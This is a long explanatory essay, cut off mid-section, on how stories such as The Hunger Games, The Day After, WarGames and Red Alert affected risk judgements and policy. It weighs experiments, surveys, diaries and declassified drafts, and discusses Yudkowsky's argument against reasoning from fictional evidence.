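# How science fiction has shaped the way policymakers and researchers frame AI threats

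## How a story can change a judgement of risk, and how to tell

President Ronald Reagan had recently watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, when he asked a White House meeting on 8 June 1983 whether something like that could really happen. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* retells the episode from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

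Stories about machines that turn on their makers are much older than any working artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians, campaigners and AI researchers regularly cite them. Whether the stories changed anyone's mind is harder to establish. A senator who mentions a film may have got the worry from it, or may have been worried already and used the film as an illustration. The difference matters most for elites, meaning the heads of government, legislators, officials, campaign leaders and leading scientists whose judgements directly affect policy or research. Political scientists have rarely studied the subject. Writing on the website Good Authority, the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris describe one exception, in which Daniel Furman and Paul Musgrave found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped parts of American foreign policymaking under Reagan and George H. W.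 Bush.

### Five things a story might change

A risk judgement is a person's view of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and what someone should do about it. A story could act on several parts of that view:

- estimated probability, the chance a person gives the harm;
- estimated severity, how bad the person expects it to be;
- salience, or how readily the issue comes to mind and how much attention it gets, whatever the person believes about it;
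- support for a policy, such as a ban or a budget;
- the threat model, a specific account of how the harm would come about: who or what causes it, by what steps, and to whom.

Suppose a senator sits on a committee that oversees the electricity grid. She puts the chance of a week-long national blackout at 1 percent per decade and expects that one would kill 5,000 people. She seldom thinks about blackouts, and when she does, she pictures foreign hackers. She opposes a bill that would make power companies keep manual switches. One evening she watches a thriller in which the grid's own software, instructed to cut costs, shuts off a city's power. The next day her estimates are the same, and she still opposes the bill. But she raises blackouts at the next three hearings, and she now asks witnesses about faulty software instead of hackers.

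The film has changed her threat model and how salient a blackout is to her. A pollster who asked her only how likely a blackout was would record no effect. Yet the change could matter a good deal later, because better firewalls protect against hackers, while bad software requires a different remedy, such as manual switches. She might vote for the bill while still putting the probability of a blackout at 1 percent. This is an effect of framing, which means describing an issue so that some features, causes and remedies stand out and others recede. Another viewer of the same film might come to think a blackout three times as likely and do nothing about it.

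### Availability, absorption and names

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well with memories of real events, since frequent events leave more memories. But a film can leave viewers with a vivid memory of something that has never happened, and that memory can affect their judgement even if they don't believe the film. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that people who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when he asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling a case from another planet. The film,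 he wrote, is "not believed, but it is cognitively available".

Relying on availability can also backfire. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who was writing a paper about self-replicating killing machines in space, expected a fictional example to raise readers' estimates of that one danger. But the commenter had also noticed that some people at a talk on the subject took it less seriously, and suspected that a single reference to science fiction leads many listeners to treat the whole argument as science fiction.

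Absorption in a story is a separate mechanism. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) used "transportation" to mean a state in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focus on a story's events. They reasoned that a reader in this state has little desire or ability to argue back. The story may also feel more like an experience than a claim.

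In their first experiment, 97 undergraduates read a nine-page account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some were told it was a newspaper report and others that it was a magazine short story. Readers whose absorption was above the median gave higher estimates of how often such stabbings happen, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 for the rest on an index that combined two eight-option questions. The label made almost no difference, though among students who remembered it correctly, those told it was fiction thought violence somewhat more likely than those told it was news.

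The experimenters measured absorption rather than assigning it, so people who already saw the world as violent may have become more absorbed in the story. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and found that prior beliefs did not predict absorption. But the belief changes they report from that check concern psychiatric patients and the justice of the world, not the frequency of stabbings. In a later experiment with 258 readers and a different story, they lowered absorption by telling some readers to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old, and agreement with the story's implications fell too. This is fairly good evidence that absorption changes beliefs, but the evidence that it changes probability estimates is thinner.

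Warning readers that a story is atypical does not seem to help much. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field, describe a study in which Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung told readers that a story about a school dropout was not a typical case. The story still influenced the readers' beliefs about why students drop out. Green and Appel also cite a 2020 meta-analysis in which stories met less resistance than other messages, even when their persuasive purpose was obvious. In one study they discuss, however, stories worked better when the arguments were weak, while plain facts seemed to work better when the arguments were strong.

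A story can also give people a shared name for a danger. The Conversation's *Could The Hunger Games turn your teen into a revolutionary* notes that George Orwell's "Big Brother" and "Thought Police" are now everyday speech. A legislator can say "Big Brother" and trust that colleagues will understand the reference to mass surveillance. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters compared this shorthand to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its data, because saying "*The Matrix*" saves a long explanation but introduces noise. "Big Brother" fits a state that watches its citizens but rather poorly fits a company that sells location data, because it implies a central tyrant who may not exist.

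### Fictional evidence

Fictional evidence is an invented event that someone uses to judge what is likely, as if it had happened. Yudkowsky's essay is the standard argument against reasoning from it. He had used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization from fictional evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of his writing appears.

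Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that storytellers choose what makes a good story. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though that may be much more probable than human heroes defeating robot warriors. Yudkowsky thinks correcting for such known distortions would not be enough, because a story contains no probabilities. A forecaster can give probabilities for several outcomes or say "I don't know", but a novelist has to pick one line of events and fill it with detail. Readers then refer to all of those details by one short title and treat them as a single assumption.

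He puts the cost in terms of information. To ask whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is to jump to what he calls a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the field of possibilities, so a claim that specific is one among 2^100, or roughly 10^30. Someone with 98 bits of evidence would have narrowed the field to four candidates, and could then sensibly ask about one of them. A person who starts from the film has skipped the 98 halvings, which is where nearly all the work lies. (The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the bits in *The Matrix*.)

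The same point follows from Bayes' rule, by which

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

A screenwriter would have written *The Matrix* whether or not machines will ever imprison anyone. The fraction is therefore about 1, and the film should not change the odds. If the writer consulted engineers, the fraction may differ slightly from 1, but then the evidence is the engineers' opinion, which one could ask them for directly.

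The main reply accepts all this but adds that stories can provide what Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, called fictional insight. As the essay *Learning from counterfactuals* restates the idea, fiction can expose a reader to a hypothesis that the reader had never considered. Nobody can apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis they have not thought of. One of Yudkowsky's commenters gave the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which may not, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. The commenter had worked out that robots which obeyed this rule literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells. That conclusion depends on the wording of the rule, so anyone can check it without supposing that the robots existed.

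The two positions are compatible, since Dai's is about the threat model and Yudkowsky's is mostly about probability. A president who sees a film and asks whether it could happen has used it properly, provided that someone then finds out. But Yudkowsky also thought the worst effect of borrowing someone else's imagination was that people stop using their own, and that objection still holds. If officials take their list of possible dangers from films, it will favour dangers that make good films, however carefully they investigate each one.

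### Grading the evidence

Claims that a story changed a policy usually rest on one of four kinds of evidence.

The weakest evidence is an anecdote told years later, such as when someone who was in the room remembers that the president could not stop talking about a film. This can establish that the film probably came up, and it can give a historian reason to check the archives. It can't establish much more, because people embellish good stories and find a film a more appealing explanation than a subcommittee. The subtitle of MEL Magazine's oral history of *WarGames* invites readers to thank the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for "the lack of accidental nuclear wars", which no recollection could establish.

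A dated document from the time, such as a diary entry or a set of minutes, is better evidence than a later recollection because it shows what came first and was written before anyone had a chance to embellish the story. If a leader writes down a new worry on the night of a screening, that is good evidence of the leader's state of mind, but it doesn't show whether the worry led to anything. An order that a president signs a year after a film's release may have been in draft before the film opened.

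A before-and-after survey compares people's answers from before and after an event, without randomly assigning who is exposed to it. It can show whether and by how much opinion moved in a large group, but it cannot separate the effect of a story from that of other news that week. People also choose whether to watch, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* describes the same difficulty in a survey of readers, since the novels may make people angry about inequality, or people who are already angry about it may be more likely to read them.

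A survey experiment deals with this by assigning people at random to different texts, images or films and comparing their answers. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference must come from the treatment, but the treatment may include more than the story. In an experiment that followed the survey reported by PsyPost, 89 Italian pupils were divided at random, and those who read *The Hunger Games* tended to become angrier about inequality. But only the readers attended meetings to discuss key passages, so the meetings may explain part of the change.

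A convincing case that a story changed a judgement of risk needs more than one kind of evidence. Experiments are the best evidence of cause, and anecdotes are the worst. But the ranking is nearly reversed for evidence about presidents and legislators, because experimenters recruit students and online workers, while an anecdote at least concerns the person who made the decision.

To show that a story changed a policy, a historian also has to estimate what would have happened without it. There is no control group for the Reagan administration and *WarGames*, so the historian has to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether officials were already drafting the measure, whether a real incident in the same months gave them reason enough to act, and whether colleagues who never saw the film came to the same view. They can also check whether the policy contains details that appear in the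 story but in none of the briefings. Sometimes the story will have changed only the date. Bringing a review forward by two years is a real effect, though a much smaller one than creating the policy.

### The dystopian-fiction experiments

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (*Perspectives on Politics*, 2018), Jones and Paris used survey experiments to test whether stories about rebellion against a cruel government make people readier to justify political violence. In three studies, they randomly assigned people to a dystopian story or to something else. The *Hunger Games* groups read about 1,700 words from the start of the novel and watched nearly 18 minutes of film clips. Participants then rated various actions against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable).

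| Study | Participants | What the groups saw | Rating of armed rebellion, dystopia minus no media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2015) | 272 online workers | *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent*, or nothing | +8 (*Hunger Games*), +10 (*Divergent*) |
| 2 (2015) | 408 students from 28 colleges | *The Hunger Games*, *Fast and Furious* clips, or nothing | +9 |
| 3 (2016) | 293 students at one university | *The Hunger Games*, news of protests in Thailand, or nothing | +5 (not statistically significant) |

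Across the three studies, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating of armed rebellion from 20 to 27 and of violent protest from 21 to 27. Ratings of peaceful civil disobedience stayed about the same (74 without the story, 73 with it). The story therefore shifted opinion about violence in particular, though most people still thought violence was hard to justify. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which test only for a rise and so make it easier for a rise to count as significant. They also checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Of the 973 people who said what they thought the study was for, 2 guessed a hypothesis correctly.

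The second and third studies used comparison groups to test which element of the *Hunger Games* clips mattered. Car chases and fist fights from *Fast and Furious* produced no significant rise, although those clips ran for under six minutes in total. They contained about as much action as the longer *Hunger Games* reel. The Thai news footage showed real crowds fighting police, and Jones and Paris report in Good Authority that it had little effect. In that study, the *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest 7 points higher than the news group did. However, the two groups differed in party allegiance, and Jones and Paris acknowledge that the news reports lacked a story's build-up and resolution. Labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference to Green and Brock's readers, so the effect most likely came from the story form rather than from the events being invented.

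Of the five outcomes, these ratings come closest to support for a policy. Jones and Paris also tested the common belief that dark fiction makes people distrust politicians, and found no sign of it. The ratings don't measure how likely people think tyranny is, so they cannot show that dystopian fiction makes it seem more probable. They also come from a single sitting, and Jones and Paris thought it highly unlikely that such stories alone would lead anyone to go out and break things in the street. The result may not hold for other genres. Jones and Paris mention work by Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young in which fiction about killer robots did not change the general public's view of autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without further human intervention), though it did appear to influence heavy consumers of science fiction.

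## The Day After and nuclear war, 1983

Survey experiments like the *Hunger Games* studies reach a few hundred people at a time. On Sunday 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, to roughly 100 million people, and several teams of researchers had questionnaires ready. President Reagan, who kept a diary, had already seen the film at Camp David.

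### A film that both sides expected to work

*The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family and airmen around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis in Germany escalates into nuclear war. Afterwards, officials ask farmers to scrape several inches of irradiated topsoil off their fields and plant again, and the farmers scoff. Squatters kill one of the farmers on his own land, and his daughter dies of radiation sickness. The film ends with the doctor weeping in the ruins of his house.

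Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, traces the idea for *The Day After* to Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, who had just seen *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Jimmy Carter was president then, so the project began before Reagan had a nuclear policy to object to. The film-makers later gave up the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war.

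The script says little about how the war starts and is mainly an argument about how severe it would be. Some of Reagan's appointees had been telling the public that a nuclear war would be survivable. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said everyone would make it if there were enough shovels. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call Reagan a liar.

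Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, saw the film as a chance to recruit. They obtained advance copies, wrote a manual for members facing local reporters and organised viewing parties through churches and colleges. One activist boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for the cause. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear doctors' group, cleared its members' schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers.

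The freeze movement's opponents expected much the same effect. They believed in deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by being able to retaliate, and feared that frightened viewers would stop supporting it. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". A 3 November memo to presidential counsellor Edwin Meese, in the Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022) folder, also predicted a significant effect on public opinion.

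Overpeck found little sign of the hysteria. The telephone lines set up for distressed viewers received few calls, and one operator said people had been thoughtful rather than panicked. Some children were frightened, while others asked when the scary part would start. A television news programme followed two families, one that supported a nuclear freeze and one that supported deterrence. The first saw the film as a slap in the face for the complacent and the second saw it as propaganda for disarmament. Neither family changed its opinion.

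### The survey on the night

Adams and colleagues (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, interviewed people across the country by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before it and 418 after. They asked about defence spending, a mutual freeze, unilateral disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and whether respondents felt they could do anything about war and peace. The answers did not change significantly on any of these questions, even when the researchers controlled for age, education, sex and party.

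The interviewers also asked whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Surprisingly, the share who declined to name either man rose from nearly 47 percent before the film to 58 percent afterwards. *Before and after the day after* (Adams, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the later journal version, describes this as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped the president.

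Samples of this size can detect a large shift but not a small one. If the sample was close to random, a five-point difference would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the survey could have missed a modest shift towards the freeze. An 11-point difference would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The rally in Reagan's image was therefore probably real, though it didn't change people's views of his weapons.

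One possible reason the film helped Reagan, even though its director described it as an attack on him, is that his administration had prepared for it. Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, that he regarded the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC as soon as the film ended. He called it a vivid portrayal of why nuclear war was unacceptable, and said that American policy had been based on this view for decades.

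White House telephone operators also had a script. The Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (2019) show the printed reply for callers: "Nothing is more important to the President than his work to prevent nuclear war." Operators were then to ask whether Reagan was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The tallies are useless as a measure of opinion, since the callers selected themselves and the question presupposes that Reagan was trying to reduce the number. But the script shows how thoroughly the White House had adopted the film's theme.

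Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup*, concludes that the administration succeeded in using the film to promote deterrence and arms control talks. The administration avoided attacking the film in public and worked with private conservative groups. The survey is consistent with that conclusion but can't confirm it, because some people in the second group may have watched Shultz before they were called, and nobody can now separate the film's effect from that of his calm appearance.

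### The survey over several weeks

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls were misleading because they concentrated on government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same respondents again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to respondents, and their estimates of its probability had changed. They gave themselves a smaller chance of surviving a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to survive one. They were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war, but more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities.

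The two studies reached different conclusions largely because they measured different outcomes, which is the usual explanation. People can think about nuclear war more often without changing sides on the freeze. But some questions appeared in both studies, and the results differed on several of them.

| Outcome | Adams and colleagues, same evening | Schofield and Pavelchak, over several weeks |
|---|---|---|
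| Salience | Not among the topics reported | Changed |
| Likelihood of nuclear war | No significant change | Changed |
| How bad it would be | No significant change in severity | Lower estimated chance of survival |
| Personal political efficacy | No significant change | Fell |
| Support for a freeze or disarmament | No change | Not among the changes reported |
| Intention to act | Not among the topics reported | Rose |

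The timing of the first interviews may explain much of the disagreement. By the evening of 20 November, Americans had been through weeks of magazine covers, school warnings and arguments about the film. If a woman's worry about nuclear war was 3 out of 10 in early November, 6 when the film began and 7 when it ended, Schofield and Pavelchak would have recorded a rise of four points. Adams and colleagues, who took their first measurement that evening, would have recorded a rise of one, and with their sample they might well have attributed it to chance.

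Schofield and Pavelchak's design would also have made small changes easier to detect, because it compared people with their own earlier answers. Adams and colleagues compared two separate groups of strangers, so ordinary differences between people added noise to the result. Interviewing people twice carries a risk, though, because the first interview may start them thinking about nuclear war.

### People who did not watch

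Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred across the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. They attributed this partly to the controversy around the film. This makes the film's own effect very hard to measure, because the change among viewers includes whatever was affecting everyone.

The natural remedy is subtraction:

film's own effect ≈ change among viewers − change among non-viewers.

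If viewers' worry rose by three points and non-viewers' by two, subtracting the second from the first would attribute one point to the film. This estimate is rough because people chose whether to watch. Non-viewers could also hear about the film from friends and newspapers, so it may have caused some of their two-point rise. The clearest sign of an effect from watching is that the intention to take part in anti-nuclear activity rose most among those who saw the film.

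A smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert and colleagues, 1985), questioned 63 undergraduates before and after the film, along with 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The paper suggests that the publicity led non-viewers to think about the subject without the film's images to make their thoughts more negative. It also acknowledges that most other studies had found nothing similar, so the result carries little weight. Still, subtracting the non-viewers' change in attitude from the viewers' would have made the film's effect look larger than the viewers' own answers did.

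Other news that autumn may also have affected the answers. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan introduced readers of the Sunday supplement *Parade* to "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva over new American missiles in Western Europe. The walkout is listed alongside Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day.

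Public fear was also already falling. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis that examined opinion polls from the period, found that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982. In one poll in late 1981, three quarters of Americans expected such a war within a few years. The film therefore reached its enormous audience after the alarm it is sometimes credited with creating had begun to fade. It could have slowed the decline, and a simple before-and-after comparison would miss that. But the polls show no new wave of fear, and Powell attributes much of the public's response to more immediate worries such as unemployment and the economy.

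### Why more thinking did not mean different views

By 1986 there were already scores of studies of the film. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) and found that the film's main effect was to make people think about nuclear war more, whether or not they had watched it. This effect faded after several weeks. People also pictured the aftermath as bleaker and in more concrete terms, with less food, less medical care and fewer survivors. Studies with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country repeatedly found no effect on nuclear policy preferences.

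Fiske's explanation, which comes from earlier experiments on attention, is that dwelling on an issue tends to strengthen people's existing responses. A supporter of the freeze who thinks about a burning Kansas City becomes a firmer supporter, while someone who believes that only a strong deterrent prevents such a fire may become firmer in that belief. The film also proposed no policy, and it had little room to win converts because 77 percent of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze.

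She reports no measurable effect on perceived likelihood or political efficacy either, which is hard to reconcile with Schofield and Pavelchak's later account. Any effect the film had on those two beliefs was evidently too small or too brief to show up under both methods.

Powell draws on a study of high-school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman that may help explain how less confidence could accompany more intention to act. They distinguished nuclear concern, meaning frequent worry, from nuclear despair, the belief that annihilation is likely and that humanity will probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less inclined. A film could plausibly raise both concern and despair, in which case the public might become more worried and more hopeless but change its behavior little.

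Viewers' behaviour changed only modestly. Fiske notes that they rang a toll-free anti-nuclear number and contacted campaign groups, mainly to ask for information. Congress, the networks and the newspapers received no flood of protest. White House operators needed a day to tally their calls, according to Overpeck, but many calls would be expected after the most-watched television film ever made. In GBH's *Forty years after "The Day After"* (2023), David Craig, a television producer and academic who wrote a book about the film, also judges that it shifted public opinion only nominally.

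### What Reagan took from it

The public's indifference on policy would matter less if the film had changed the president, and the best evidence on that is his diary from the time. Reagan watched a tape at Camp David on 10 October, nearly six weeks before the broadcast. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day describes the film as powerfully done and says that it "left me greatly depressed". He added that he could see why none of the advertising slots had sold.

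Later accounts often stop there, but in the same entry Reagan concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". His reaction fits Fiske's pattern. Reagan hated the idea of nuclear war and believed that American strength prevented it. The film intensified that hatred, and he responded by reaffirming the need for a deterrent.

Reagan's diary entry of 18 November, which includes the plan to take the film over, also records a briefing that makes the film's effect hard to isolate. That day Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took him through the complete American plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He had requested the plan in October 1981. Reagan called the briefing "a most sobering experience". He also wrote that the Soviets seemed so afraid of being attacked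 that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to do it. If he was gloomier about nuclear war by the end of November, the briefing explains the change at least as well as the film does.

Reagan wrote about the film again in his memoirs, after leaving office. In Overpeck's summary, the film showed him that nuclear war was unwinnable, and he ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, when he learned that officers on both sides thought such a war could be won. But Reagan had announced that programme in March 1983, seven months before he saw the tape, and had said publicly in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The film can't have been the source of either idea, though it may have added urgency to both.

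Reagan still went ahead with deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles and Tomahawk cruise missiles in Europe, because he believed they would push the Soviets back to the negotiating table. Two days after the broadcast, he said that the film contained nothing people didn't already know. Overpeck finds that it had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and the record for those months supports that.

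### Did it lead to the 1987 treaty?

Popular retellings make the larger claim that the film helped bring about the change in Reagan that made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 possible. In the treaty, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles at the centre of the dispute in Europe. Lowry's CNN article *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* says the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) includes it among the events of autumn 1983 that produced a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy, but acknowledges that the missiles were still deployed.

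American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* describes the political scientist Beth Fischer's argument that Reagan turned towards conciliation before Gorbachev came to power. She listed *The Day After* among the causes, together with Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow so much that Soviet forces went on alert. The timing is suggestive, since Reagan gave a speech about the United States and the Soviet Union's common interest in avoiding war on 16 January 1984, fourteen weeks after watching the tape.

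But Reagan's earlier position was less hawkish than the thesis of a turn requires. *Cold War Termination* itself objects that he was more complex than Fischer suggests and already had advisers pulling him in both directions. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018) argues that from early in his presidency he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and talk to Soviet leaders. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist who wrote the January speech, had joined the White House staff some months earlier. By his account, his recruiters told him that the president had decided it was time to negotiate.

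The treaty's central idea also predates the film. On 18 November 1981, almost exactly two years before the broadcast, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues in Boston Review that the proposal was a response to mass protest in Western Europe. An assistant secretary of state joked to a campaigner that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners. Some officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

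Moscow refused, and talks did not resume until more than a year after the walkout. The deadlock broke only in February 1987, more than three years after the film aired, when Gorbachev offered to settle the missile issue separately from the dispute over Reagan's missile shield. Notes of a Soviet leadership meeting that month show him describing the offer as a response to world public opinion.

Historians disagree about what mattered most, but none of the following explanations depends on *The Day After*. George H. W. Bush credited the American arms build-up, and some historians agree. Wittner credits the anti-nuclear movement, which influenced Reagan through Congress, nervous allies and the 1984 election. Leffler gives Gorbachev more credit than Reagan, but considers Reagan indispensable as a partner whose sincerity reassured Gorbachev.

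The film fits most easily into Wittner's account as one more source of public pressure, but it put little pressure on Reagan. Although his campaign strategists regarded fear of nuclear war as a serious weakness in 1984, surveys show that the issue's salience faded within weeks of the broadcast and that support for the freeze did not change. On the night itself, the film made people less inclined to link Reagan with nuclear war.

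The treaty also has no detail that seems to come from the film. The missiles that destroy Kansas City in the film are long-range weapons, which the treaty did not cover. An earlier version of the script mentioned the Pershing missiles that the treaty would remove, but the film-makers cut the line. At most, the evidence suggests that the film deepened Reagan's existing dread of nuclear war, as did a war plan and a frightened adversary in the same months.

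### An earlier novel and a later film

*Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller by the British writer Peter George, more plausibly affected how a strategist reasoned. In the novel, an American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own authority, and the two governments have to cooperate to prevent a war that neither wants. Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, discussed the book in "Meteors, Mischief, and War", a 1960 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He treated the plot as a threat model, using it to think through how an accident or an unauthorised act could grow into a war.

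Schelling later credited *Red Alert* with making officials see the value of a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The 1960 article is good evidence for part of this account, since it shows a strategist using the novel before the line existed. The claim that the novel persuaded officials rests on recollection, and there are other strong explanations. Others were calling for a direct link by 1960, among them Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and the governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963. *Red Alert* may have helped spread the idea, but the crisis gave both governments a reason to act on it.

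In 2025 a film again drew an official response. Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* follows the White House and the military through the minutes after an unidentified attacker launches a missile at Chicago. American interceptors, which an adviser gives a 61 percent chance of success, fail to stop it. In an internal memo dated 16 October 2025 and obtained by Bloomberg, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency prepared its staff to rebut this portrayal. According to the memo, the real interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade.

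Reagan's officials could praise *The Day After* because they agreed that nuclear war would be terrible, but the agency could not praise a film about the failure of its own product. The memo is evidence that officials thought the film might lower confidence in missile defence, but not that anyone's confidence fell. The 1983 memo to Meese had likewise forecast an effect. The agency's perfect record covered only four intercept tests, from 2014 to 2023. If the film's 61 percent were the true success rate for each test, four hits in a row would still happen about one time in seven.

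## WarGames and computer security, 1983 to 1987

Reagan saw *WarGames*, a lighter film about nuclear war, four months before he watched *The Day After*. In *WarGames*, a teenager uses a home computer and a modem to dial into the computer at NORAD, the command that watches for an attack on North America. He thinks he has found a new game and starts to play Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war and very nearly starts one. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that nothing else, in print or on film, had affected American cybersecurity policy more directly. Much of that claim can be checked against declassified drafts and congressional reports.

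### From the screening to the directive

Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters of *WarGames*, arranged the screening. The Reagans had often been his parents' dinner guests. Shortly before the film opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, signalled that he would call, and rang her office the next day. The Reagans watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, a day after its release. The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* cites the Reagan Library's list of films the couple saw for that date. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, remembers being in the room.

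The account of what happened next comes from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, published more than thirty years later. Kaplan describes a White House meeting on 8 June about a new nuclear missile and arms talks, attended by cabinet secretaries, sixteen members of Congress and General Vessey of the Joint Chiefs. Reagan put down his index cards, retold the film's plot at length and asked Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than the president thought. According to Kaplan, the question set off memos, studies and working groups that led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. Weinberg also mentions that Reagan raised the film with congressmen, but does not claim to have witnessed the conversation.

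An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated 7 September. Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive by President Carter on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the president's question. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, supplied the draft. The CIA officer warned that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial. Neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames* or the president's question, though officials would have had little reason to cite a film in either.

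The administration was already replacing Carter's directives in this field. On 13 June, five days after the meeting and before Vessey had replied, Reagan signed the White House's *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983), which replaced a Carter directive on wartime communications. His staff can hardly have written it in five days. The 1977 directive might well have come up for revision that year without *WarGames*, so the most the film could have done was lead the administration to include computers in the new policy.

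In notes that run from December 1983 to February 1984, the CIA (1983) recorded that its deputy director had succeeded in getting computers taken out of the draft. Then, on 6 February, CIA staff learned that the NSA had written a new version containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". If the president's alarm about computers had been driving the work, the CIA should have found it difficult to remove them. The NSA seems to have been a more persistent advocate for including them than the president was.

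The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a signed directive, opens with the "unprecedented growth" of telecommunications and information processing. A late draft names foreign nations as the main users of the technology for breaking into such systems, and adds that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It makes the secretary of defense responsible for protecting government systems and the NSA's director the "national manager" who would do the work. Officials were to begin with computers connected to telecommunications lines.

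### Why Vessey could answer in a week

Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for command, control, communications and intelligence. Latham had worked at the NSA and knew how its staff got into other countries' systems. His reply, which Vessey passed on, took little research because specialists had been discussing the problem since the 1960s.

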